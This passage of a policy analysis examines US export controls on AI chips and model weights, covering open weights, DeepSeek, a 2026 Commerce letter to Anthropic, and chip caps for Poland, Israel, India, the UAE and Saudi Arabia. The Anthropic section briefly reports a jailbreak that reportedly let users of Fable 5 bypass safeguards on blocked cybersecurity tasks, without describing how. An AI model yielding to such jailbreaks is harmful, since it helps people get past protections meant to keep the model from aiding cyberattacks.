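Cloud companies posed a problem for the control because a customer could rent chips in the United States and send the trained weights abroad. For example, the American subsidiary of a Brazilian company could rent a cluster in Texas and train a model above the threshold. Nothing would leave the country during training, but the provider would then hand over the weights, and the subsidiary could send them to its parent within hours.

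BIS responded with a "red flag", an entry in its published list of warning signs for exporters. A provider in this position should ask whether the customer intends to export the model and, if so, either apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. BIS warned that if the weights were exported without a licence, the provider might have aided the violation. It did not ban providers from renting out the chips.

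VEUs faced stricter terms. Without permission from BIS, they could not train a model above the threshold for a customer based outside tier 1, wherever the chips were, or for themselves in a tier 2 country. They could fine-tune an existing model there (train it further for a particular purpose) if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25, which is enough to change the model considerably.

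A different limit, also partly set at 25%, applied to closed models that companies derived from open ones. These stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the number in the moving threshold, whichever was higher. (In the preamble BIS gave the first figure as 2 × 10^25.)

VEUs had to keep the weights of controlled models on dedicated machines that held no other organisation's data. They also had to limit how fast data could leave through every connection to the weights. If someone could extract all the weights in six months or less, the VEU had to restrict access to a narrow interface that it had reviewed for security. Extracting a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, in six months requires about 63 kilobytes a second. Many home internet connections are faster than that, so most useful connections would have needed the narrow interface.

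Most customers use closed models through a website or an application programming interface (API), which connects the model to the customer's own software, while the developer keeps the weights. BIS imposed no new restrictions on this kind of access. It wanted people around the world to use advanced American models while the weights stayed in secure places, and its guidelines expressly allowed VEUs to sell API access and rent out chips for running models.

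The Brazilian bank could therefore have used the best American model on the day it came out, but it could not have run the model on its own, altered it freely or kept it if the developer withdrew the service. 4E091 bears on which countries *hold* advanced closed models, but forecasters can infer very little from it about which countries use them.

### Open weights

BIS exempted open weights entirely, partly because American export regulations generally do not cover published technology. BIS also defended the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and judged the best open models less powerful than the best closed ones. Small research groups had used open weights to study safety and defend against cyberattacks, and small companies had used them to build some of the leading translation tools. BIS concluded that "for now" these benefits outweighed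 the risks, and said the government would keep watching.

Other defenders doubt that a restriction would work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likens open weights to encryption software, which spreads as soon as someone posts it, rather than to centrifuges, which a government can find and count. On this view, a ban moves risky activity to places that are harder to see, and governments should concentrate on hardware.

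*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) centers on the fact that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can take them back. Leaving open weights uncontrolled "for now" therefore meant that if BIS changed its mind after a dangerous release, it could restrict only future models.

*The open weight paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and calls the weights control "largely symbolic" because of its exemptions. The rule's text supports this. If BIS had refused a developer permission to send its weights to one bank in Mumbai, the developer could still have published them for everyone, including users in China, without breaking the rule. The guidelines for VEUs also have a clause protecting "intentional publication".

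In January 2025, the control was more than symbolic. The companies with the most valuable closed models did not want to publish them, and the control targeted theft and private transfers that might lead to theft. Exempting published weights does not weaken the control against either, although an open model with the same capabilities would.

In August 2026, the Trump administration completed a voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced models before release. Like the Diffusion Rule, it appeared to exempt open weights, according to Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials had told AI companies that week they might later extend the scheme to open models.

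### DeepSeek and the distance between open and closed models

The first test of the control came on 20 January 2025, five days after the rule's publication, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. In DeepSeek's own benchmark results, R1 roughly matched o1, a reasoning model whose full version OpenAI had released the month before.

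R1 started from the base of an earlier DeepSeek model, V3. According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, each token passes through 37 billion of the model's parameters, and the training data came to 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula above:

**6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations**

DeepSeek's V3 was trained with about a thirtieth of the threshold compute, so it would have needed no licence under 4E091 even as a closed American model. R1 did not move the threshold either, because anyone could match its performance with far fewer than 10^26 operations. A closed model trained with more compute than the threshold would have stayed under control even if it were weaker than R1.

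BIS was closer to right about hardware. It wrote in the rule's preamble that training an advanced model takes thousands of advanced chips over several months or more. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s, Nvidia's China version of the H100, for about two months. The company did need hardware of the class under export control, but less of it than the threshold implied.

R1 also raises doubts about training computation as a proxy for capability. DeepSeek later said that R1's additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for V3. R1 scored 80% on a competition mathematics test, up from 39% for V3. Some of that gain came from R1's long answers, which use computing power each time someone asks a question. 4E091 did not count those operations. OpenAI's GPT-5 is another example. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in September 2025 that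 GPT-5 had used less training computation than GPT-4.5, a weaker OpenAI model from earlier the same year.

All of this is compatible with BIS's claim, which was only that more computation improves a model of a given design. Epoch AI also expected OpenAI's next generation of models to need more computation again. But as methods improve, a fixed number of operations corresponds to higher capability each year. The number of operations alone is therefore a poor way to compare a 2025 model with a 2023 one, or models from different companies.

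The lag between closed and open models matters more for the control's purpose. If open models match closed ones after a year, restricting a closed model's weights denies a foreign buyer that capability for a year at most. NTIA, the Commerce Department agency whose 2024 report BIS cited when it exempted open weights, had called closed models' capabilities good indicators of what open models might do later. In November 2024, Epoch AI estimated the lag at about one year. In October 2025, using its own index of capabilities, it estimated an average lag of about three months.

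The two estimates use different methods, so the fall from twelve months to three is not a reliable measure of the trend, and neither estimate covers 2026 models. Both also average over many skills, so open models could be close behind in mathematics but much further behind in finding software vulnerabilities, a skill closer to what worried BIS. Still, with a lag of three months the control would protect little, especially if officials took most of that time to process a licence.

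### The June 2026 letter to Anthropic

BIS never enforced 4E091. When the Commerce Department next restricted advanced models, it used a letter to a single company.

On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the AI developer Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times and based on a copy of the letter. Lutnick gave no reason, but Anthropic said it believed officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards, that let users of Fable 5 carry out cybersecurity tasks the company had blocked.

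That account is disputed. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) traces the warning to a researcher at Amazon, whose chief executive passed it on. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive research, and that a report with a single source instead blamed fears about a group linked to China.

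*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. BIS had never used this second power to require a licence for every foreigner.

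| | ECCN 4E091 | Letter of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of closed models above a threshold | Two named families of models, including online access |
| Tier 1 companies | Mostly exempt | Not exempt |
| Foreign staff of American developers | Permanent employees exempt | Licence needed |
| Use through an API | Unrestricted | Licence needed for foreign persons |

The letter's most important change was to cover online access. In three advisory opinions since 2009, BIS had treated remote use as outside export law, and the Diffusion Rule had not restricted API access. Under the letter, a question typed in Paris counted as an export, just as a copied file would. Hoefer points out that the regulations were written for separate transfers of an identifiable item and are awkward to apply to a continuously available service.

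Anthropic could not reliably screen its users by nationality at short notice, so on the evening of 12 June it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not restrict. The company objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its authority.

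The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, a second letter let selected "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5, the more widely used model, remained restricted. The department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. *Sovereign by necessity?* records that international access to Fable 5 returned the next day with tighter safeguards.

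During those two and a half weeks, a country's 2025 tier did not predict its access to these models. France and Brazil had the same access, and the United States did too until the second letter.

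## Poland, Israel and India: friendly countries under a cap

Tier 1 included 10 of the European Union's 27 members and 13 of NATO's 32, counting the United States. Poland, a NATO member that borders Ukraine, was in tier 2. Israel and India, which are outside NATO but work closely with Washington on defence and technology, were also in tier 2. BIS never explained these placements individually, but they can be checked against the three governments' objections, how much computing power each country had or planned, and how much the rule would have let it buy.

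### The split in the European Union

The European Parliament's briefing *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) names the 17 capped EU members. They are all 13 countries that joined the EU in 2004 or later, plus Austria, Greece, Luxembourg and Portugal.

The European Commission objected on the day BIS released the rule. *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* described the EU as "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and said it should be able to buy American chips without limits. MEPs added that sorting member states into different tiers threatened the EU's single market, in which goods and companies are supposed to move freely between countries.

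The rule would have interfered with that movement in both directions. A Polish company could not have built freely in Berlin, because BIS classified buyers by their headquarters, and a German company would have needed American authorisation to move its chips to Warsaw. Renting would have been much easier, since a Warsaw start-up could have used chips in Frankfurt for almost anything short of training a frontier model. The split would therefore have affected companies' choice of where to build more than their access to computing power.

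Differences in export law do not explain the split very well, since Poland and France follow the same EU regulation on exporting goods with both civilian and military uses. But national authorities issue the licences and enforce the regulation, so BIS may have trusted some of them more than others.

### Poland

Krzysztof Gawkowski, Poland's digital affairs minister, called the decision to put the country in tier 2 "incomprehensible", and his ministry said nobody had consulted it, according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). The foreign ministry raised the matter with the American ambassador, who promised further consultations. Two months later, Gawkowski's deputy, Dariusz Standerski, told Reuters that the Biden administration had been "unable to provide us with a specific reason" for the placement, as Erling reported.

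Poland had plenty of room under its cap in the short run. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, put the number of advanced GPUs in the country at around 5,000, mostly in universities and research centres. According to Notes from Poland's *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries* (2025), Standerski said that Poland was using less than 10% of the limit and that the restrictions would not hold back its AI development in 2025 or 2026, though he expected a long-term problem. Both figures understate the room, because chips that arrived before 2025 did not count towards the cap, so Poland would have started with its whole allocation.

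Poland's later plans were much larger. The Gaia AI Factory, a public computing centre in Kraków, is to have about 1,000 GPUs, according to EuroHPC JU, the EU's supercomputing body. Poland also planned to apply for one of the EU's "AI gigafactories", with around 30,000 GPUs, according to Poland Insight's *Poland's planned AI gigafactories could strengthen Europe's digital sovereignty*. That many H100s would take up 60% of the country allocation. The same number of B300s would equal about 106,000 H100s, slightly more than the doubled allocation that a government could get by giving assurances.

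A gigafactory using B300s would therefore have needed National VEU status, which would have allowed that many chips from early 2026. The difficulty would have been that a European public project, intended partly to reduce dependence on foreign technology, would have had to meet a US government security standard and open its records to US inspectors.

Standerski also complained about uncertainty, which a larger cap would not remove. Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025) translates his remark that public procurement was hard to plan because the limits ran to 2027 but a new administration might rearrange the map completely, as it later did.

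### Israel

Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, for an exemption in person in February 2025, but Lutnick made no promises, according to Axios' *Netanyahu asked U.S. for AI chip export waiver* (2025). A senior Trump administration official said the administration could not start making exceptions because this was a matter of national security.

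Orit Farkash-Hacohen, who chaired the innovation committee in Israel's parliament, took Israel's tier 2 status as a sign that Washington did not consider the country aligned with its vision for AI. Ynetnews' *Left out of the future* reports her remarks and also says that the defence establishment was hurrying to buy chips before the restrictions took effect. The rush is one of the few recorded effects of the rule on purchases, and it brought chips into a tier 2 country sooner.

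Axios judged that the immediate damage was mostly to Israel's reputation. Most Israeli companies and institutions were expected to stay under the small-order limit of 1,700 H100-equivalents a year, according to Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel*. Later deployments were also small next to the cap. In October 2025 the cloud company Nebius (2025) opened a data centre with 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips, which it called one of the country's largest GPU cloud deployments. At about 2.3 H100-equivalents per B200, the data centre would use some 9,100, or 18% of the cap. Nebius also provides Israel's national supercomputer, through which the government plans to allocate 1,000 B200s over several years, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Access to National Supercomputer is Open* (2026). These figures are not a national total, because they leave out military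 systems and data centres that companies run for themselves.

Nebius has its headquarters in Amsterdam, so it would have been a tier 1 company with several options. With ordinary licences, its chips would have counted against Israel's allocation. As a National VEU, it could have had up to 100,000 H100-equivalents in Israel by the end of 2025. As a Universal VEU, it would have faced a 7% limit per country, so it would have had to own at least 130,000 worldwide to install the 9,100.

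Globes was more worried that Amazon, Microsoft and Google might build elsewhere, since they would have had to ration their capacity across all of tier 2. Israeli ministries also feared that entrepreneurs would found their AI companies abroad. The headquarters test gave entrepreneurs a reason to do so, because an Israeli founder's company would have been a tier 1 buyer if its parent company were American.

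### India

India's government complained less in public. Its technology ministry began discussing the rule with other departments, according to Outlook Business' *Will American Curbs on AI Chip Exports Hurt India's AI Mission*. In a joint statement in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi and President Trump agreed to draw up a plan for building more American AI infrastructure in India and promised to speed up the same chip exports that the rule limited. Officials, companies and experts from both countries discussed this conflict at a meeting that April. *The India-U.S. TRUST Initiative* (Chaudhuri and Mohanty, 2025) reports that participants generally agreed that the rule's aims were sound but that the US should revise it.

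In January, Sahu and Rao wrote in *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) that the government's IndiaAI programme aimed for 10,000 to 18,000 GPUs, far below the cap. By the end of May the programme had passed 34,000, according to the Ministry of Electronics and IT's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). If all of these had been H100s imported under licence from 2025 on, they would have used 68% of the 50,000 allowed.

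The number then grew slowly, to 38,231 by March 2026, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). The public programme added only about 4,000 GPUs in those ten months, even though BIS was not enforcing any cap, so something else was holding it back. At the April meeting, companies had complained about unreliable power, slow approvals and the cost of financing data centres.

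*Computational Resource Control*, an analysis from IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, concluded that the cap of 790 million TPP might allow only about 25,000 H100s. It used the chip's advertised speed on sparse data, but BIS specifies the dense figure, which doubles the number to 50,000.

An executive at an American chip company made a better argument at the April meeting, saying that India would soon breach the cap. The executive said the cap would allow only roughly 17,000 newer chips, and that demand for running AI models was rising. The executive also cited the 7% limit on American cloud companies. That limit was separate from the country allocation, but it mattered in India because several of these companies already had large operations there. A Universal VEU would have needed about 1.4 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 100,000 in India.

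Private plans were much larger. The conglomerate Reliance and Nvidia planned a one-gigawatt data centre in Gujarat. At about 1.4 kilowatts per H100, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them, more than twice what a National VEU could have had in 2027. Newer chips deliver more TPP per watt, so a data centre filled with them would have exceeded the limit by even more. However, it probably would not have been full by 2027.

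| Country | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of the 50,000 allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | About 5,000 installed by January 2025 | About 5,000 if all H100s | 10%, but exempt as older stock |
| Poland | 30,000 in the planned gigafactory | 30,000 if H100s, 106,000 if B300s | 60% to 212% |
| Israel | 4,000 B200s at Nebius, October 2025 | 9,100 | 18% |
| India | 34,000 in the public programme, May 2025 | 34,000 if all H100s | 68% |
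| India | One-gigawatt site planned by Reliance | About 700,000 if H100s | 1,400% |

Sahu and Rao considered National VEU status the main route for India, but thought it implausible that BIS would approve any Indian company without assurances from the Indian government. Smaller data-centre operators would have struggled to meet the American security standard, and some Indian firms would have had to replace Chinese equipment.

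The cap was no obstacle to what was already running in the three countries in early 2025. It would have mattered for the largest projects of 2026 and 2027, most of which would have depended mainly on whether BIS approved a VEU.

### The case for the placement

The rule's defenders could justify capping Poland and Israel without claiming that either was unfriendly. CSIS describes the tiers as an admission that American officials cannot police every data centre, so they would instead reduce the surplus of chips in places from which some might reach China. On this reasoning, an ally should be judged by whether it can and will stop re-exports. CSIS suggests that Washington also applied an unofficial criterion, passing over otherwise dependable allies that lacked the institutions or the rigour to enforce export controls like its own.

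The evidence for such a filter is strongest for Israel. According to Globes, the US had been asking Israel since 2021 for rules to prevent technology from leaking to China. The two governments signed a memorandum, but the Israeli government fell before they could conclude a full agreement, and the next government did not make the agreement a priority. Globes presents this as the presumed reason Israel was placed in tier 2, since no American official had confirmed it.

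The reasoning for India is more speculative. CSIS points to the country's tradition of nonalignment, and Sahu and Rao mention re-exports to Russia as the kind of lapse that might lead to tighter limits. Almost the only explanation for Poland is CSIS's general remark that officials had flagged countries in Eastern Europe as diversion risks. If BIS had evidence about Polish enforcement, it did not share it with the Polish government.

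The placement also gave Washington more bargaining power than it had over tier 1 countries, which had little reason to offer security commitments in exchange for chips. Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025) treats the rule as a diplomatic tool because a government that wanted more chips would have to offer such commitments.

By May 2025, American negotiators wanted Israel to extend its export controls to more technology companies and screen Chinese investment more strictly, according to Globes' *US chip export rules cancellation unlikely to help Israel soon*. Israel was ready to compromise on export controls immediately, but the Americans were slow to respond. A source told the newspaper that about a hundred other countries were competing for deals. The US had leverage but too few negotiators to use it on every country. The US kept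 making these demands after announcing that it would drop the tiers, which suggests that its leverage came from its control over the chips and did not require a published cap.

### Objections to a single middle tier

Critics often pointed out that Israel was in the same group as Yemen. Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs* quotes Ken Glueck, an executive at the cloud company Oracle, using this example. It fairly describes the starting terms. BIS could have answered that tier 2 was only a default, and that it would have distinguished between the two countries when their governments offered assurances or their companies applied for VEU status. But the distinction would then have depended on negotiations that had not begun, and BIS offered no procedure for reaching tier 1 afterwards.

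The uniform allocation of 50,000 H100-equivalents also ignored population. It came to about 5,000 per million people in Israel, 1,300 in Poland and 34 in India. Participants in the April meeting recommended setting caps by population, the scale of AI adoption and friendliness to the United States. The first two criteria would be fairer to India, but they have little to do with the security problem, because a cluster large enough to train a frontier model poses much the same risk in a small country as in a large one.

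The diplomatic damage is harder to assess, because the evidence is almost all statements. President Andrzej Duda said that Poland had been placed among countries the US did not consider its most trusted. The founder of a Polish AI company said that the classification "may be the greatest allied betrayal since World War II". DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology industry association, warned of tension between NATO allies. An article in Small Wars Journal nevertheless predicted that Poland would keep buying American weapons and hosting American troops, and it attributed much of the anger to a hurried announcement without consultation. BIS cited the harm of downgrading dozens of countries to "second-tier status" when it announced that it would rescind the rule.

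Small Wars Journal also cites the sale of F-35 fighters to Poland as a sign that Washington trusts the country to protect sensitive American technology. That trust does not automatically extend to graphics processors, because an air force keeps its fighters on guarded bases under an agreement between governments, while chips go to private companies that can resell them. But the risk of resale is a reason to impose conditions on the companies, which the VEU programme already did, and it applies equally to private buyers in Spain.

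### The argument that buyers would turn to China

American technology companies had a different objection, that the caps would help Chinese suppliers. Oracle warned that the rule would hand "most of the global AI and GPU market to our Chinese competitors". The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia called for changes in February 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025). In April, seven Republican senators told Lutnick that the rule would drive customers to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China. The companies stood to lose sales, but independent critics made a similar case. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) argues that the limits would encourage other countries to build computing systems without American technology.

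For this to happen, a buyer would have to reach its limit and find no other way to get more American chips. A Chinese company would need suitable chips to spare, and the buyer would have to accept them even though most AI software is written for Nvidia's hardware. The rule also discouraged this, because a data-centre company that depended on Chinese AI chips could not become a VEU. Switching to Huawei for some chips could therefore have meant losing access to many more from Nvidia.

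Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional committee in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips that year and that most or all would go to customers in China. Huawei's leading model at the time, the Ascend 910C, is equivalent to about 0.8 H100s. Kessler's estimate therefore implies a maximum output of about 160,000 H100-equivalents for the year, about what three tier 2 countries could buy under their ordinary allocations.

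Other estimates are higher. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 production, which implies some 300,000 for 2025. Bloomberg later reported that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, was aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, though Cambricon disputed the report. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations estimated in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and 4% in 2026. The 2026 figures are all plans or forecasts, and actual deliveries may have differed.

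Huawei's known chip exports were tiny. In May 2025, a Malaysian official announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei chips, but her office withdrew the statement a day later. In July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not closed any deals.

These numbers are strong evidence against Oracle's prediction for 2025. Huawei could not have taken most of the world market when it barely made enough chips for its customers at home, and CSIS had already concluded in February that it could not replace Nvidia in the short term. The numbers are weaker evidence about 2027, when the caps would have affected more buyers. If Huawei made 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and exported a tenth of them, that would be 48,000 H100-equivalents, nearly another country allocation. Exports on that scale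 would help one capped country considerably, even though Nvidia would lose little.

Low exports also cannot show what capped buyers would have done, because BIS never enforced the caps and nobody ran out of allocation. Buyers who could still get Nvidia chips had little reason to look elsewhere. They also had a new reason to avoid Huawei, because BIS warned on the day it announced the rescission that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world risked violating American export controls. The production figures give an upper limit on substitution, but not an estimate of how much the caps would have caused.

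Countries can also reduce their dependence without buying Chinese chips, and a count of Huawei's exports would not include these shifts. CSIS thought a group of tier 2 countries might develop a modest set of their own AI technologies or adopt open models, which the weights control did not cover. DeepSeek's models were already available and run on American hardware. India's technology minister has talked of an Indian GPU by 2029. The Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025) suggests this could be a response to American attempts to control the technology.

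## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: from a fixed cap to negotiated quantities

Some of the largest computing projects planned for tier 2 countries were in the Persian Gulf. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had cheap energy, large state investment funds and plans to sell computing power to other countries, so the caps would have affected them sooner than they affected Poland or Israel. Both instead negotiated chip quantities with the Trump administration.

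The UAE and Saudi Arabia had already been dealing with BIS case by case. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* lists both among the countries to which BIS extended its chip restrictions in October 2023. Officials worried that Chinese companies would obtain chips through the region. A year later, BIS let data centres there apply for an early form of VEU status, with inspections and limits on quantity, according to Silicon's *US Moves To Facilitate AI Chip Shipments To Middle East*. By then the Abu Dhabi AI company G42, which had worked with Huawei, had agreed to use American technology as part of a $1.5 billion investment deal with Microsoft.

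### What the January 2025 rule would have allowed

The Diffusion Rule treated the two countries identically:

| Route | Likely users | Limit in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licences | Buyers without VEU status | 50,000 per country for 2025 to 2027, or up to 100,000 after government assurances |
| National VEU | G42 in the UAE, Humain in Saudi Arabia | 100,000 per company by the end of 2025, 270,000 by the end of 2026, 320,000 in 2027 |
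| Universal VEU | Large American cloud companies | 7% of the company's worldwide total |
| Small orders | Universities and smaller firms | 1,700 per buyer per year |

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund did not launch Humain until May 2025, but a state-backed data-centre company was the obvious candidate for National status. With one National VEU and the doubled allocation, either country could have received 420,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, not counting chips deployed by American cloud companies. Reaching that total would also have required negotiations, but under a published maximum.

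### The announcements of May 2025

BIS announced the rescission during President Trump's visit to the region. According to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*, the administration planned to set export levels through agreements with individual countries, and Nvidia and AMD announced major Saudi deals within hours. Microsoft already had licences to ship some AI chips to the UAE, so the article overstates the earlier restrictions when it describes both countries as having been denied them.

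BIS kept the older licence requirement for most of the Middle East, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* points out. The administration could therefore drop the caps and still control how many chips the Gulf received.

The American and Emirati governments announced a data-centre campus near Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) describes the first phase, Stargate UAE, as a 1 GW cluster that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The first 200 megawatts (MW) were due in 2026.

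These figures measure electric power, so they need to be converted to chip counts. EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026) reports that Humain expects 14 MW to run about 6,000 of Nvidia's B300 processors, or about 2.3 kilowatts each. At that rate, the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could run about 86,000 B300s, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. The 1 GW phase could hold 1.5 million H100-equivalents and the full campus 7.6 million. Under the Diffusion Rule, one National VEU could have filled the first 200 MW by 2027, but the 1 GW phase would have taken five and the full campus 24.

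Reuters separately reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. The number came from unnamed sources while the terms were still under negotiation, so it is weak evidence of what either government finally accepted. If the chips were B300s, one year's imports would equal about 1.8 million H100s, or 35 times the three-year country allocation.

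In Saudi Arabia, Humain planned to start with 18,000 Nvidia GB300s and build up to 500 MW over five years, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* puts the eventual number at several hundred thousand processors. The first 18,000 would equal 64,000 H100s if "a GB300" means one AI processor, or 127,000 if it means a unit containing two. Either amount would have exceeded the basic country allocation.

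The White House said that in return for the campus, the UAE would invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful" as those in the UAE.

### Licences granted in 2025

Microsoft's licences are the best documented. In November 2025, the company disclosed that licences from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE. (The A100 is the generation before the H100.) The Trump administration had granted it further licences in September 2025, which required stricter safeguards and allowed it to ship GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s.

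Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for American companies' projects in the UAE, possibly including Microsoft's, but none for G42. The report linked the approvals to Emirati plans to invest an equal amount in the United States. The obligation the White House had described in May was based on computing capacity rather than money. Equal investment could fail to produce equal capacity if building costs differ or if the money goes into something other than data centres.

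On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the announcement gave few details about them.

The table compares these licences with the caps that BIS had declined to enforce. Microsoft did not explain how it calculated its A100 equivalents, so the first row is based on the assumption that it used TPP, which is about 4,990 for an A100.

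| Licence | TPP | H100-equivalents | Share of country allocation | Share of National VEU limit at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, September 2025 | 302 million | 19,000 | 38% | 24% |
| G42 or Humain, if a GB300 is one AI processor | 1,960 million | 124,000 | 248% | 124% |
| G42 or Humain, if a GB300 is the whole unit | 3,920 million | 248,000 | 496% | 248% |

Each local company's licence was far larger than its country's whole allocation of 790 million TPP. The licences were closer to the National VEU limit, which rose every quarter and would have passed 1,960 million TPP in the second quarter of 2026 and 3,920 million in the fourth. The Trump administration therefore licensed G42 and Humain to buy about as many chips as the Diffusion Rule might have allowed them within a year, if BIS had accepted them as VEUs.

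The approvals that Bloomberg reported are harder to compare with the rule's limits. If we assume for illustration that a B300 and its share of a server cost about $50,000, a billion dollars would buy 20,000 of them, or about 71,000 H100-equivalents. Several billion dollars' worth would exceed the country allocation several times over, but might still fit within the VEU limits if three or four companies shared the chips.

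### Deliveries and working systems by late 2026

The first buildings in Abu Dhabi went up quickly. In August 2026, Greg Jasmin, an executive at Khazna, the company building the data centres, said it had enclosed two 100 MW buildings and was installing equipment. Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* reports that he expected customers to receive capacity that year, though Khazna has an interest in reassuring them. In late October, The National reported that it was unclear how far the first phase had progressed.

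War had complicated the project by then. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's military named Stargate as a target in a video in April. According to The National, Reuters reported in September that the UAE was reworking the 5 GW plan into a network of smaller sites with air defences and underground facilities. Each site would need its own grid connection and backup power. Splitting the chips across sites can also slow large training runs, so the 5 GW would be less useful for training than at a single site.

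AMD, Cisco and Humain announced on 31 August 2026 that a cluster of AMD's MI355X processors was running in Saudi Arabia, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026). TelecomTV reports that Humain's cloud service was already using Nvidia B300s for government and business customers. Neither article gives the number of chips.

| Project | Announced | Licensed | Delivered | Operating |
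|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, Abu Dhabi campus | 7.6 million in 5 GW, with the first 300,000 due in 2026 | No total for the site | Equipment on site, chip count unclear | Unclear in late October 2026 |
| UAE, G42 | 350,000 a year (Reuters, if B300s) | 124,000 to 248,000 | Unclear | Unclear |
| UAE, Microsoft | $15.2 billion of investment, 2023 to 2029 | About 26,000 | At least 6,800 by November 2025 | Unclear |
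| Saudi Arabia, Humain with Nvidia | 64,000 to 127,000 at first | 124,000 to 248,000 | Some B300s | Some B300s |
| Saudi Arabia, Humain with AMD | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Possibly under the same licence | Some MI355Xs | Some MI355Xs |

Quantities are in H100-equivalents unless the table gives another unit. Some of G42's chips will presumably go to the campus, so adding the rows would count those chips twice.

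Humain's later orders suggest that something other than licences held it back. In October 2026, it planned to install about 6,000 B300s from the fourth quarter and 21,000 of Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin processors from mid-2027. The total is below the 35,000 chips it could buy under its 2025 licence, although the newer chips are more powerful and each would use up more of the licence.

The 27,000 chips need 84 MW, about 5% of the 1.7 GW that Humain was targeting for 2027. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports plans for up to 250 MW more with AMD, starting in 2027. Humain also needs paying customers. According to EnterpriseAM, Humain's first foreign customer, Nebius, has signed only a preliminary framework for up to 50 MW, with capacity arriving from late 2027.

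Electricity is another limit. The National calculates that the full Abu Dhabi campus would add a quarter to the UAE's electricity consumption.

### Approved companies in the UAE

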